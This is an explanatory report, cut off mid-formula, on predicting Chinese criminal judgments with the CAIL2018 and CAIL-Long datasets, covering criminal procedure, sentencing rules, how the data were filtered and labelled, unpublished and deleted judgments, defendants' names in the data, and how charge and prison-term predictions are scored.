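# Legal judgment prediction on the CAIL datasets and the risks of using it to decide criminal cases

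## Criminal judgments in China and the task of predicting them

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's decision from a text that describes the case. Much of the research on it uses CAIL2018, a public dataset of 2,676,075 Chinese criminal cases, named after the 2018 Chinese AI and Law challenge. *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, illustrates it with the case of a defendant surnamed Hu. The court convicted Hu of intentional injury under Article 234 of China's Criminal Law and imposed a 12-month prison term. The paper includes only the opening words of the facts, "The Defendant Hu".

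A model working on this case would get the whole fact description, which is the part of the judgment in which the court sets out what happened. *Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) requires the model to return a list of the relevant law articles (numbered provisions of the Criminal Law), a list of charges (the named crimes of which the court convicted the defendant), and the prison term as a whole number of months. For Hu, the right answers are Article 234, intentional injury and 12 months. The model gets witness statements, medical reports and defence arguments only where the court included them in its account of the facts. It gives no reasons for its answers. All three answers presuppose a conviction, and the dataset contains almost no acquittals.

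### From the police to the court

In a Chinese criminal case, the police investigate, the procuratorate (the state prosecution service) approves arrests and decides whether to bring charges, and the court tries the case. Only a court can find anyone guilty. The Criminal Procedure Law sets out this division, and it is available in English as China Justice Observer's *Criminal Procedure Law of China (2018)* (2018).

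In an injury case, the police question the suspect and witnesses and commission experts to assess technical matters such as how badly the victim was hurt. The expert opinion is important because the severity of the injury largely determines which sentences the court can impose. If the police find that the suspect should not face criminal liability, they must drop the case. Otherwise, they send the procuratorate a written opinion recommending prosecution, along with the file and the evidence.

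The procuratorate normally has one month to decide whether to prosecute, with 15 more days for a complex case. Prosecutors question the suspect, hear the defence lawyer and the victim, and check whether the evidence is sufficient and the police have chosen the right charge. They can send the file back for further investigation at most twice. If the evidence still falls short after that, they must decide not to prosecute. They must also decide not to prosecute when no facts point to a crime, and they may do so when the offence is minor and needs no punishment.

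Shi and Zhao (2022) describe a minor case from Cengong County in *什么是“当宽则宽，该严则严”*, an article in the prosecutors' newspaper Procuratorate Daily. A suspect surnamed Jiang had fallen out with another villager over a road. The prosecutor brought in the local government and the village committee, and the two sides agreed to share the road and maintain it together. Jiang apologised and paid more than 30,000 yuan for medical costs, lost wages and other losses, and the victim signed a letter of forgiveness. At a hearing on 8 May 2020, everyone invited to give a view favoured dropping the case, and the procuratorate dropped it the next day. No court wrote a judgment about Jiang, so a dataset of judgments could not include the case, even if its facts closely resembled Hu's.

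Suspects who plead guilty and accept punishment go through a shorter procedure. They sign a statement in the presence of a lawyer, and the prosecutor recommends a sentence to the court, including whether to grant probation. The court "shall generally adopt" both the charge and the recommendation, unless, for example, the conduct was no crime or the plea was involuntary. When a suspect pleads guilty this way, the sentence length in the judgment therefore usually comes from the prosecutor's recommendation. These rules are in the version of the law that took effect in October 2018, a few months after Xiao and colleagues released their paper, so the courts decided the cases in CAIL2018 under earlier versions.

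At trial, a panel of three judges, or of three or seven judges and lay assessors combined, hears the evidence, the arguments and the defendant's final statement. It then finds the defendant guilty, innocent, or innocent because the evidence is insufficient. A single judge can try simpler cases. An expedited procedure is available for defendants who plead guilty and face three years or less. Under it, the court generally skips the examination of evidence and the debate, and must finish within ten days, or fifteen if the sentence may exceed one year. An injury case with a 12-month sentence could be tried this way today if the defendant and victim had settled any claim for compensation. The defendant has ten days to appeal. The higher court reviews the facts and the law afresh, and it may not increase the sentence when only the defence has appealed.

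Parts of this procedure will probably change soon. China's top legislature began deliberating a 55-article draft amendment to the Criminal Procedure Law on 2 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China mulls amendments to Criminal Procedure Law to better protect rights* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese report, *人大常委会丨我国拟修改刑事诉讼法推进刑事法治建设* (2026), lists the presumption of innocence and leniency for guilty pleas among the provisions under revision. China Daily's *Draft amendment to Criminal Procedure Law boosts legal aid* (2026) reports that prosecutors would also have to ensure that a legal aid agency appoints a lawyer for any unrepresented suspect who faces three years or more in prison. Many people accused of causing minor injury would fall below that threshold.

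### What a written judgment contains

Chinese judgments follow a standard layout that identifies the parties, sets out the facts, gives the court's view and states the result. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes the facts as the judge's summary of what the evidence established, and the court's view as the judge's explanation of the decision. The result names the law articles, the charge and the sentence.

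This regularity made CAIL2018 possible. Xiao and colleagues collected the documents from China Judgments Online, the Supreme People's Court's public website of court decisions, and kept only those that suited the task. They used the fact description as the input and extracted the law articles, the charge and the prison term from the result, using search patterns that match set phrases. The dataset leaves out the court's view, where the judge explains why the facts amount to the crime, so a model trained on it learns from the facts and the result without the reasoning that connects them.

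### How a judge arrives at 12 months

The Criminal Law sets one or more sentencing ranges for each crime, and the facts determine which range applies. In China Daily's translation, *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), Article 234 sets three ranges for intentional injury. The basic range is up to three years in prison, with short-term custody (one to six months) and non-custodial correction (served in the community) as milder options. Causing serious injury carries three to ten years in prison. If the victim dies, or if the offender uses especially cruel means and leaves the victim severely disabled, the range runs from ten years in prison to life imprisonment or death.

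Hu's 12 months falls in the basic range, which covers minor-injury cases. In *关于依法妥善办理轻伤害案件的指导意见* (2023), the Supreme People's Procuratorate and the Ministry of Public Security define these as cases under the first paragraph of Article 234 in which the harm reaches the "minor injury" grade of an official appraisal standard.

Within a sentencing range, the judge weighs the facts, the nature and circumstances of the crime and the harm to society. Chinese law distinguishes a "lighter" punishment, which stays inside the range, from a "mitigated" one, which falls in the next range down. Under the general part of the National People's Congress's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), a suspect who confesses truthfully after being caught may get a lighter punishment, and one who surrenders voluntarily may get a lighter or a mitigated one. A repeat offender, meaning someone who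 commits another crime punishable by imprisonment within five years of finishing a prison sentence, must get a heavier punishment. A person who injures an attacker in justifiable defence bears no criminal liability.

So the 12-month term does not show what Hu did. It could be a mid-range sentence for a minor injury, or a mitigated sentence for a serious one after a voluntary surrender. It also does not show that Hu went to prison, because courts may grant probation on terms of up to three years, and an offender who completes probation without a violation never serves the term. Entrants in the challenge had to predict a number of months, with no separate answer for probation.

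Official sentencing guidance narrows the judge's choice further. The version that the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate brought into force on 1 July 2021 covers 23 common crimes, including intentional injury, according to a Xinhua report (Luo, 2021). The judge picks a starting point from the basic facts of the crime, adds time for further facts to reach a baseline, and then adjusts the baseline by a percentage for circumstances such as a confession. In an invented example, a starting point of 12 months plus three for a further injury gives a baseline of 15 months, and a one-fifth reduction for confessing brings it back to 12.

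In practice, judges apply this arithmetic unevenly. In *量刑指导意见的司法实践与重构*, Peng used statistical models to study theft sentences and found that mitigating circumstances changed prison terms less than aggravating ones did. A model trained on past sentences would learn this imbalance too, if it holds in the training cases.

The charge determines which sentencing ranges are available. If Hu had used the same violence to take the victim's phone, the crime would have been robbery under Article 263, which starts at three years, according to the property chapter in China Daily's translation. Zhong and colleagues describe this dependence as one difficulty of the task, because the charge has to fit the law article and the term has to fit both. They also note that some charges, such as robbery and theft, differ in only a few elements, and that the prison term depends on details that a program may miss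 in the text, such as the defendant's age or the sum of money involved.

### Classifiers, labels and test sets

Most systems for this task are classifiers, programs that assign an input to one or more categories from a fixed list. CAIL2018 has a list of 202 charges and another of 183 law articles. A typical classifier takes a fact description, computes a score for every entry, and returns the entry with the highest score or every entry that scores above some threshold.

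The program learns the rules for those scores from examples that come with the right answer, called the label. Hu's case has three labels, for the law article, the charge and the prison term. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its outputs come closer to the labels of the cases in the training set. Researchers then measure the model on a test set of cases it did not see in training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising. Xiao and colleagues split their data at random into 1,710,856 training cases and 965,219 test cases.

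A weakness of a random split is that it puts old and new cases in both the training and test sets. The challenge partly dealt with this. After the contestants had fixed their final models, the organisers collected 35,922 newly published documents for the last round of testing.

The labels record what courts decided. If a court convicted the wrong person or chose the wrong charge, a model that predicts the same outcome is scored as correct. High scores therefore show that a model agrees with past judgments, but not that its predictions are legally correct.

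Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions and write, became common after the 2018 challenge. Contestants in that challenge mostly used smaller neural networks built to classify text. A researcher can give an LLM the fact description and ask in ordinary Chinese which crime the facts amount to, without training it on any CAIL cases. The LLM can also write out reasons or name a charge that is not on the list of 202.

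### Where the task came from

Attempts to predict court decisions are older than machine learning. Fred Kort published a mathematical analysis of the United States Supreme Court's "right to counsel" cases in 1957, and Stuart Nagel and S. Sidney Ulmer followed with statistical studies in 1963. According to Cui and colleagues, the work of the 1950s described each case by 26 factual elements, using 14 cases to fit the method and 14 to test it. Xiao and colleagues say that early studies mostly analysed results and did not predict them, although Kort's title included the word "predicting". From the 2000s researchers applied machine learning to the text of cases, including Chinese criminal charges in 2006 and the European Court of Human Rights in 2016, and later used neural networks. In the view of Xiao and colleagues, the field still lacked a good public dataset in 2018.

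People from Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the China Justice Big Data Institute and the Supreme People's Court organised the 2018 CAIL challenge. The court, which publishes the judgments, thus also helped organise the effort to predict them. The challenge drew 601 teams, with 1,144 contestants from 269 organisations, and 202 teams submitted models. Judging by its name, one team in the published results came from the High Court of Anhui province and was developing guidance on similar cases there.

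Zhong and colleagues hoped that a good system would help people who do not know the law and serve as a reference for professionals such as lawyers and judges. Cui and colleagues later gave workload as a reason for such systems, citing lawyers in Louisiana who handle up to 50 cases a day and 38 million pending cases in India. Those figures show a shortage of legal help, but we can learn little from them about Chinese criminal courts because they come from other legal systems. Zhong and colleagues also describe a more ambitious goal, training a "machine judge", a few lines before they mention a reference for professionals. A judge who gets a suggested sentence of 12 months can check it against the file and the sentencing range, but someone in Hu's position, without a lawyer, mostly cannot.

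## How the CAIL datasets are built from published judgments

Hu's case is in CAIL2018 because it passed every filter used to build the dataset. Xiao and colleagues began with 5,730,302 criminal documents from China Judgments Online and filtered out a little over half of them. They describe each filter in a sentence or two and do not report how many documents it removed, but other studies give an idea of some of the losses.

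### From 5.7 million documents to 2.7 million cases

The website holds five types of criminal document, which Xiao and colleagues translate as judgments, verdicts, conciliation statements, decision letters and notices. They kept only the judgments, because they needed a result to predict. By "verdict" they probably mean a ruling, which Chinese courts use for procedural decisions and for reducing a prisoner's sentence. Rulings make up a large share of the material. Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, worked with their own copy of the 42 million cases that Chinese courts made public between January 2014 and September 2018. For the years 2013 to 2017, it contains 904,866 decisions on changing a prisoner's sentence. Excluding these decisions does little harm to the task, because they come after the conviction.

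When a higher court upholds a conviction on appeal, it issues a ruling, which the filter removes, but when it changes the sentence, it issues a new judgment. None of the filters that Xiao and colleagues describe separates trial judgments from appeal judgments. A case in which the higher court cut the sentence could therefore be in the dataset twice, with nearly the same facts and two different prison terms.

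The labels are extracted from the judgments with search patterns called regular expressions. The result in Hu's judgment would have cited Article 234 and then said roughly, "Defendant Hu committed the crime of intentional injury; fixed-term imprisonment of one year." In Chinese, the name of the charge comes between the words for "committed" and "crime", so one pattern can pick out the text between them. Another can find the length of time after "imprisonment", which can then be converted from one year to 12 months.

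Extracting labels with patterns works as long as the wording is regular and the passage contains only one number. But a defendant convicted of both theft and injury gets a term for each crime and then a combined term, and a suspended sentence has a probation period next to the prison term. If the pattern picks the wrong number, the label is wrong. COHUBICOL's *Chinese AI and Law dataset (CAIL2018)*, a review of the dataset by a European research project on computational law, notes that it is unknown whether anyone checked the cases where the patterns found contradictory candidates or whether the program discarded them. Neither of the organisers' two papers reports comparing the extracted labels with a human reading of the judgments. With millions of cases, a few errors would not matter much for common charges, but they would matter more for a charge with only 30 or 40 examples.

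Xiao and colleagues also dropped every case with more than one defendant, because a program would have to work out who did what and give each person a separate answer. This probably removed many cases. In MAMD, another Chinese dataset, described by Cui and colleagues, about 30% of 164,997 cases had several defendants. All the defendants faced the same charges in about 90% of those, so the filter may have been stricter than necessary for predicting charges. Sentences are harder to predict, because the person who planned a robbery and the person who kept watch can get very different terms for the same crime. The filter removes much of group and organised crime, although a joint crime can still appear in the dataset if the court tried the participants separately.

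The next filter removed charges and law articles that appear fewer than 30 times, along with their cases. Xiao and colleagues give insulting the national flag and jailbreak as examples of rare charges. This filter removed few cases but many kinds of crime. Liebman and colleagues extracted 374 criminal charges from their copy of the website, while CAIL2018 has 202. Slander had 12 cases in 2015 and 21 in 2016 in Liebman and colleagues' data, so it is close to the cut-off. A classifier trained on CAIL2018 will either name some other crime or return nothing when given the facts of a jailbreak. The 202 remaining charges are also very unevenly represented, which affects how to interpret the scores.

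### The articles that were cut

Xiao and colleagues also filtered out the first 102 articles of the Criminal Law, because they are "not relevant to specific charges". Articles 1 to 101 form the law's general part, which contains the rules that apply to all crimes. Article 102 is the first article of the special part and defines treason, so the filter removed one article too many. Treason cases are so rare that the frequency filter would probably have removed them anyway.

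The other removed articles matter much more. Article 17 sets the age of criminal responsibility, which is normally 16 but lower for certain grave crimes. Under Article 18, people are not criminally responsible for harm they cause while mental illness leaves them unable to recognise or control what they are doing. Article 20 covers justifiable defence. If the defender goes clearly beyond what was necessary and causes serious harm, the court must mitigate the punishment or waive it. Articles 22 to 24 cover preparing, attempting and abandoning a crime, and Articles 25 to 29 cover joint crimes, including the reduced punishment for accessories. Articles 65, 67 and 72 contain the rules on repeat offenders, voluntary surrender, confession and probation, all of which could have affected Hu's 12-month sentence.

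The organisers seem to have deleted the numbers of general articles from the labels but kept the cases. Courts usually cite several articles in one judgment. The average is 3.81 in FLA, a dataset of 60,000 Chinese criminal cases that Cui and colleagues describe. Removing every case that cites a general article would have left very little of CAIL2018.

If Hu had gone to the police voluntarily, the court would have cited Article 67 next to Article 234, but the record would still show only Article 234. During training, the model would get a short prison term without the rule that shortened it. It could learn that surrender goes with shorter terms only if the court mentioned the surrender in the facts. Leaving out general articles like Article 67 is reasonable for matching facts to crimes, because they can appear next to almost any charge, but it is much harder to defend for predicting sentences.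 A model with this list of labels also cannot predict that Article 18 or Article 20 applies, and under those articles someone who injured another person may bear no criminal responsibility.

### What one record contains

Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, hosts a copy of the dataset. Its *Dataset Card for CAIL 2018* lists eight fields per case, and the example that Xiao and colleagues printed fills in most of them for Hu.

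| Field | Content | Hu's case |
|---|---|---|
| fact | Fact description | Begins "The Defendant Hu" |
| relevant_articles | Numbers of the law articles | 234 |
| accusation | Charges | Intentional injury |
| criminals | Name of the defendant | Hu |
| imprisonment | Prison term in months | 12 |
| punish_of_money | Fine | Not in the printed example |
| life_imprisonment | Yes or no | No |
| death_penalty | Yes or no | No |

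Each record lists the articles and charges, because one defendant can be guilty of several crimes, but gives the prison term as a single number. For a defendant with two convictions, the record therefore does not show how much of the term is for each crime.

The records have no field for the date, court, place or case number. COHUBICOL points out that the organisers do not state the period the judgments come from, and that a model trained on them cannot take changes in the law into account. The law changed in that period. Until the Ninth Amendment to the Criminal Law took effect in November 2015, an official who embezzled 150,000 yuan faced at least ten years in prison. The amendment removed the fixed sums, and after a judicial interpretation of April 2016 the same amount normally meant three years or less. Two records with the same facts can therefore have very different terms, both correct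 when imposed, and nothing in the data explains the difference. A 2013 judicial interpretation also lets each province set its own threshold for criminal theft between 1,000 and 3,000 yuan, so stealing a phone worth 1,500 yuan can be a crime in one province and not in another. The fact description may mention a date or a town, but a program would have to extract it from the text.

Most of the judgments in CAIL2018 probably date from 2014 to early 2018. Liebman and colleagues' copy of the website contains 180,814 first-instance criminal cases from 2013 and 773,367 from 2014, when the Supreme People's Court required courts across the country to post most decisions.

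### Small, large and smaller still

The CAIL2018 files on Hugging Face contain 2,168,025 cases, about half a million fewer than the 2,676,075 given in the paper's abstract. They consist of the challenge's training set, a first-stage test set of 217,016 cases, the final test set and 204,231 cases from a practice round. According to COHUBICOL, the organisers describe two releases, CAIL2018-Small with 196,000 cases and CAIL2018-Large with 1.5 million, but do not explain how they chose the cases for each. The practice files seem to be the small release and the training file, with 1.7 million cases, the large one, although neither count matches exactly.

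Later researchers filtered the data again, and Cui and colleagues list the resulting datasets. TOPJUDGE-CAIL, made for a model that predicts articles, charges and prison terms together, has 113,536 cases covering 105 articles, 122 charges and 11 classes of prison term. Its makers removed every case with more than one charge and kept only charges that occur more than 100 times. QAjudge-CAIL, built with similar rules, has 13,423 cases, 19 articles and 20 charges.

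Each of these choices makes the task easier. Removing cases with several charges takes out few cases (in FLA, 3.56% had more than one charge), but those are the cases where the court had to combine sentences. Cutting the charges from 202 to 20 leaves out most of the criminal law. Replacing sentence lengths in months with 11 classes means a model no longer has to choose between 12 months and 14. When two papers report results "on CAIL2018", one may have used 1.7 million cases and the other fewer than 14,000, so readers should check the number of cases and charges before comparing scores.

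### CAIL-Long

In *Lawformer*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2021) built a second dataset to test their language model for long legal documents, because the cases in CAIL2018 are much shorter than real ones. In their sample of criminal and civil cases, the fact description averaged 1,260 tokens (a token is a unit of text, in Chinese often a single character), and 64% of the cases were longer than 512 tokens, the most that the usual models of the time could read. They do not explain why the CAIL2018 cases are shorter. Part of the reason may be that CAIL2018 leaves out cases with several defendants, which take longer to describe.

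CAIL-Long was built in the same way as CAIL2018. It follows the length distribution of real cases and adds civil disputes. The labels for criminal cases cover 201 charges, 244 law articles and prison terms from 0 to 180 months. The labels for civil cases cover 330 law articles and 257 causes of action, which are the legal categories of the disputes.

The size of CAIL-Long is uncertain. The text of the paper gives 1,129,053 criminal and 1,099,605 civil cases, but its table of statistics gives 115,849 and 113,656, roughly a tenth as many. The introduction refers to "hundreds of thousands" of cases, which fits the table better. Cui and colleagues repeat the large numbers in their text and the small ones in their table. The million-case figures could describe a larger collection from which the authors drew the final dataset, but the paper does not mention one.

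### Judgments that never reach the website

Everything described so far starts from documents that courts have put online. This leaves out cases that never produce a judgment, like Jiang's, which the procuratorate dropped, and cases whose judgments the court does not publish.

According to *Mass Digitization of Chinese Court Decisions* (Liebman, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), the Supreme People's Court's rules exempt from publication cases involving state secrets, crimes committed by minors, divorce, custody and most disputes that end in mediation. The rules also let a court hold back any other case that it considers unsuitable. Since 2016, a court that does this has had to post the case number and a reason, but in 2023 Liebman and colleagues could find only one provincial high court, in Jilin, that did so consistently. The rules set no penalty for failing to publish. Courts have also posted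 tens of thousands of divorce cases by mistake.

Of these exemptions, the one for minors matters most for CAIL2018. If courts followed it, the dataset has almost no defendants under 18, so a model trained on it has had little chance to learn how courts sentence minors, for whom the law requires a lighter or mitigated punishment.

The total number of missing cases is hard to establish because Chinese courts do not systematically publish their individual caseloads. National totals do exist, and Liebman and colleagues set them against their own copy of the website for first-instance criminal cases:

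| Year of decision | Cases in official statistics | Cases in the researchers' copy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 953,977 | 180,814 | 19% |
| 2014 | 1,023,017 | 773,367 | 76% |
| 2015 | 1,099,205 | 815,723 | 74% |
| 2016 | 1,115,873 | 820,734 | 74% |
| 2017 | 1,296,650 | 782,588 | 60% |

The drop in 2017 is mostly due to courts posting judgments some time after deciding them. By August 2021 the website had 958,641 of that year's cases, or 74%. Xiao and colleagues collected their documents by the middle of 2018, so the same delay would have affected their data.

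In *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, Wu and Yang (2026) estimate how many of each court's cases were never published. Courts number their cases in order within each year and type, so the total can be estimated from the numbers on the published judgments. Statisticians in the Second World War estimated German tank production in the same way, from the serial numbers of captured tanks. The standard formula is the highest case number, plus that number divided by the number of published judgments, minus one. If a court published 60 criminal judgments from one year and the highest case number among them is 90, the estimate is 90 + 90/60 − 1, or about 90 cases, of which the court published two thirds. Wu and Yang tested their estimates on 110 data points from court work reports and internal statistics from Henan province, and the median error for criminal cases was 4.1%. They estimate that courts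 published about 68% of their criminal cases from 2013 to 2018, compared with 57% of administrative cases and 40% of civil cases.

About a third of criminal cases are missing from the published record, and not at random. Courts in many coastal provinces publish a larger share than courts in the west, and the record is especially thin in Xinjiang and Tibet. Publication rates also differ widely within provinces. Liebman and colleagues (2020) studied 1,058,986 documents from Henan, which has 184 courts, and found that rates varied widely from court to court, even after accounting for the level of the court, local income, population and the share of cases that ended in mediation. In 2016, an average of 47% of decisions of all kinds were still missing. Liebman and colleagues criticise other researchers for mentioning the gaps briefly and then reporting frequencies as if the data were complete.

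The same criticism applies to most uses of CAIL2018. If courts withhold their more difficult or sensitive cases, a model is neither trained nor tested on them, and its score reflects only how it does on the cases courts were willing to publish. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for CAIL2018, and doing so would be difficult because the records don't include the court or place.

### Deleted judgments and falling uploads

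Published judgments can also be removed. Liebman and colleagues counted the criminal cases from 2013 to 2018 on the website in August 2020 and again in July 2021, and found 633,153 fewer the second time, a drop of 9%. For some crimes, almost no cases were left. Their copy has 23,044 cases from 2015 of "picking quarrels and causing trouble", a broad public-order offence that the authorities sometimes use against dissidents and petitioners, but the website had none in July 2021. Extortion cases went from 4,152 to zero and illegal business activities cases from 4,603 to one.

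The researchers read random samples of the deleted cases and found that most were routine. They think a few sensitive cases led officials to remove the whole category, a pattern they call "sensitivity contagion". They also point to concerns about the courts' image and copycat crimes. When cases involving a crime disappeared everywhere, the decision was probably national, but provinces also differed. Guangdong removed all 84 of its first-instance cases on trafficking women or children, while Henan, which had the most such cases, showed no reduction.

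The organisers of CAIL2018 collected their data before these deletions, so the dataset almost certainly contains thousands of judgments that are no longer on the official website. It is therefore more complete than a dataset collected from the site in the summer of 2021, which would have had practically no examples of extortion. Because of the deletions, researchers cannot always check a doubtful label against the original judgment.

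Courts have also posted fewer new judgments. Uploads of all kinds of document fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to 14.9 million in 2021, 10.4 million in 2022 and about 5 million in 2023, then rose to 9.69 million in 2024 and 10.98 million in 2025, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), a report on AI in the Shenzhen courts by the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Criminal cases fell further than the total. In October 2023, Liebman and colleagues found on the website 1,484,669 criminal cases decided in 2019 but only 177,350 decided in 2022.

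In 2023 the Supreme People's Court's general office also issued a notice about a new national database of judgments. The database began operating in January 2024, and only court staff can search it, through the courts' internal network. Wu and Yang write that many observers expected it to replace China Judgments Online. It has not, and the public site had more than 166 million judgments in July 2026. Wu and Yang do not yet know whether uploads have recovered evenly across regions and types of case.

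These changes affect anyone who wants to update CAIL2018. The Criminal Law has changed since 2018, so a model needs recent judgments to be useful today. Fewer of these are public than before, and the gaps are in different places. The courts can train on the internal database, but outside researchers would then have no equivalent data to check the results.

### Names in the data

One of the eight fields is the defendant's name. In the printed example, the Chinese text masks the name by giving only Hu's surname, followed by a character that means "a certain". According to COHUBICOL, the data as a whole does not appear to be anonymised. The Hugging Face page lists the licence as "unknown", and its section on personal and sensitive information is blank.

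The organisers' two papers do not discuss the names. Their position can only be guessed from their decision to reuse documents that the Supreme People's Court had already published, with the court's participation. One co-author, Jianfeng Xu, was the director of the court's information centre, according to COHUBICOL. The argument that the information was already public has some force, but the names are easier to search in a downloadable file than on the court's website. Since September 2020, users of China Judgments Online have had to register with a phone number, and the site shows no more than 600 results per search. Anyone with the CAIL2018 files can search all the names at once, offline and without registering.

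The defendant's name is also of little use for the task, since none of the three answers in the challenge depends on it. The organisers could have replaced it with a number.

Publishing judgments can harm the people named in them. Liebman and colleagues mention a report of someone who lost a job offer after the employer looked up a court case, and some people within the courts argue that publication makes it harder for offenders to return to society. Courts sometimes take a judgment down because a party complains or the court failed to hide personal details. China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in late 2021, has made commercial legal databases more careful, and some have removed the names of judges. Taking a judgment down from the official site does not change the copies of CAIL2018 that people have already downloaded, so if Hu's full name is in one of them, it will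 stay there.

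## How predictions are scored

A program scores a model by comparing its predictions with the labels taken from the judgments. A predicted law article or charge is either right or wrong, but a predicted prison term can be close to the real one or far from it. For the 2018 challenge, Zhong and colleagues therefore scored articles and charges with one set of formulas and prison terms with another.

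### Counting right and wrong charges

Accuracy is the share of cases for which the prediction is right. The other common measures start from one charge at a time. For theft, the program counts the cases where the court and the model both named theft (true positives, TP), those where only the model did (false positives, FP) and those where only the court did (false negatives, FN). Three scores follow from these counts:

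- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the model's theft answers that were right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real theft cases that the model found
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if precision and recall both are

Suppose a test set has 100 thefts and 10 robberies. The model labels 95 of the thefts correctly and the other five as robbery. It labels two of the robberies correctly and the other eight as theft.

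| | Theft | Robbery | Counts added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 95 | 2 | 97 |
| FP | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| FN | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Precision | 0.922 | 0.286 | 0.882 |
| Recall | 0.950 | 0.200 | 0.882 |
| F1 | 0.936 | 0.235 | 0.882 |

Micro-F1 adds up the counts for all charges before calculating F1, which gives 0.882 here. Macro-F1 calculates F1 for each charge and then takes the plain average, (0.936 + 0.235) / 2, or 0.586. The ten robberies are only 9% of the cases, but the F1 for robbery has half the weight in macro-F1. Macro-precision and macro-recall are also plain averages over charges. When every case has one charge and the model predicts exactly one, each mistake adds one false positive and one false negative, so micro-F1 equals accuracy (here 97 out of 110).

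For articles and for charges, Zhong and colleagues averaged micro-F1 and macro-F1 and multiplied by 100. The invented model would get 73.4.

Some researchers calculate macro-F1 by averaging the separate F1 scores for each charge, while others average precision and recall over all charges and put the two averages into the F1 formula. *VERDICT* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which compares a team of cooperating LLMs with ten older methods, seems to use both methods in one results table. On law articles, its simplest neural network has a macro-F1 of 60.18, within 0.01 of what the formula gives for its macro-precision (62.14) and macro-recall (58.35). TopJudge, an older system, has a macro-F1 of 73.72, below both its macro-precision (76.59) and its macro-recall (74.84). The formula can't produce a number below both of its inputs, so this score must be an average of separate F1 scores.

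Accuracy has a similar problem. The formula that Cui and colleagues give also counts true negatives, the charges that both the court and the model left out. With 202 possible charges and one correct charge per case, a model that predicted one wrong charge every time would still agree with the court on 200 of the 202, for an accuracy of 99%. The accuracies that researchers report on CAIL2018 are probably just the share of cases predicted correctly, but few papers state this.

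### Ten charges and the other 192

The choice between micro and macro scores matters so much because some charges in CAIL2018 are far more common than others. Xiao and colleagues report that the ten most common charges cover 79.0% of the cases and the ten rarest cover 0.12%. That is an average of about 211,000 cases for each common charge and about 320 for each rare one.

A model that recognises every case of the ten most common charges but never predicts the other 192 has an accuracy of about 79%. Its macro-recall, the average of its recall on each charge, is only about 5% (10/202), because its recall is 100% for ten charges and zero for the rest. A reader given only the accuracy would think the model could recognise most charges, when it recognises only ten.

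The model's micro-F1 depends on what it does with the remaining 21% of cases. If it always picks one of its ten charges, micro-F1 is 0.79, the same as accuracy. If it leaves those cases blank, it produces no false positives, and micro-F1 rises to 0.88. The challenge's scoring therefore gave some reward for leaving out low-confidence charges.

Many researchers prefer macro-F1 because of the imbalance. *Distinguish Confusion in Legal Judgment Prediction via Revised Relation Knowledge* (2024), for example, relies mainly on it. But a handful of cases can move macro-F1. If the 35,922 cases in the last round of the 2018 challenge had the same mix of charges as the whole dataset, the ten rarest charges had about 43 cases in total, or about four each. Missing one more case would then lower the recall for that charge by 25 points. On a list of 202 charges, raising the F1 for one charge from zero to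 perfect adds about half a point to macro-F1, however few cases the charge has. The 2024 paper reports a gain of 0.51% in charge F1 over the previous best method on a small version of CAIL2018.

Small test sets make this worse. *Enabling Discriminative Reasoning in LLMs for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2024) uses 1,120 test cases from a version of CAIL2018 with 191 charges. With the usual imbalance, 10 charges would account for most of those cases and the other 181 would share roughly 235, so many charges would have one test case or none. Recall for a charge with no cases is zero divided by zero, so the result depends on how the researcher's software handles that.

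### The first results

Xiao and colleagues published the first scores along with the dataset. They tested three standard text classifiers: a support vector machine, which worked from the weighted frequencies of 5,000 words; FastText, a simple and fast classifier; and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes filters over groups of two to five neighbouring words. Their results for charges, on 965,219 test cases, were:

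| Model | Accuracy | Macro-precision | Macro-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 94.0% | 73.9% | 56.2% |
| FastText | 94.3% | 50.9% | 39.7% |
| CNN | 97.6% | 37.0% | 21.4% |

The CNN has the best accuracy but the worst macro scores, and the opposite is true of the support vector machine. The pattern is the same for law articles. The CNN would be close to useless for unusual crimes, even though it would look like the better choice for a court that mostly hears theft and dangerous driving cases.

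The CNN's accuracy of 97.6% is hard to reconcile with its macro-recall of 21.4%. A model would get about that recall if it found every case of 43 charges and none of the other 159. If the CNN was wrong in only 2.4% of cases, the 159 or so rarest charges can't make up much more than 2.4% of the data. That is just possible, but the ten rarest charges average 0.012% of the data each, and 159 charges of that size would already come to 1.9%. Xiao and colleagues don't give their formula for accuracy, so they may not have calculated it as the share of cases predicted correctly.

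The contestants in the 2018 challenge did far better on rare charges. These are four of the eleven teams in the published results, which come from the 35,922 new cases:

| Team | Charges, micro-F1 | Charges, macro-F1 | Articles, micro-F1 | Articles, macro-F1 | Prison-term score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nevermore | 0.962 | 0.836 | 0.958 | 0.781 | 77.57 |
| HFL | 0.958 | 0.811 | 0.953 | 0.769 | 77.70 |
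| Anhui High Court team | 0.950 | 0.803 | 0.946 | 0.756 | 72.24 |
| DG | 0.949 | 0.755 | 0.945 | 0.717 | 76.18 |

The team called nevermore was best on charges and articles, and HFL was best on prison terms. Across all eleven teams, micro-F1 for charges varies by only 2.5 points, while macro-F1 varies by 8. Good entries differed from average ones mainly in how they handled the rare charges.

The introduction to the overview paper gives slightly higher best scores of 90.62, 87.91 and 78.22 for the three tasks. By the paper's formula, nevermore's final-round results come to 89.9 for charges and about 87 for articles. Zhong and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the higher scores may come from the earlier test round. If so, the models' scores fell by less than a point on each task when they were tested on new cases. This would be reassuring, although the new cases were only months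 newer than the training data and came from the same website.

### Scoring a prison term

For prison terms, Zhong and colleagues measure how far apart the real term t and the predicted term t′ are, both in months, on a logarithmic scale:

d = |log(t + 1) − log(t′ + 1)|

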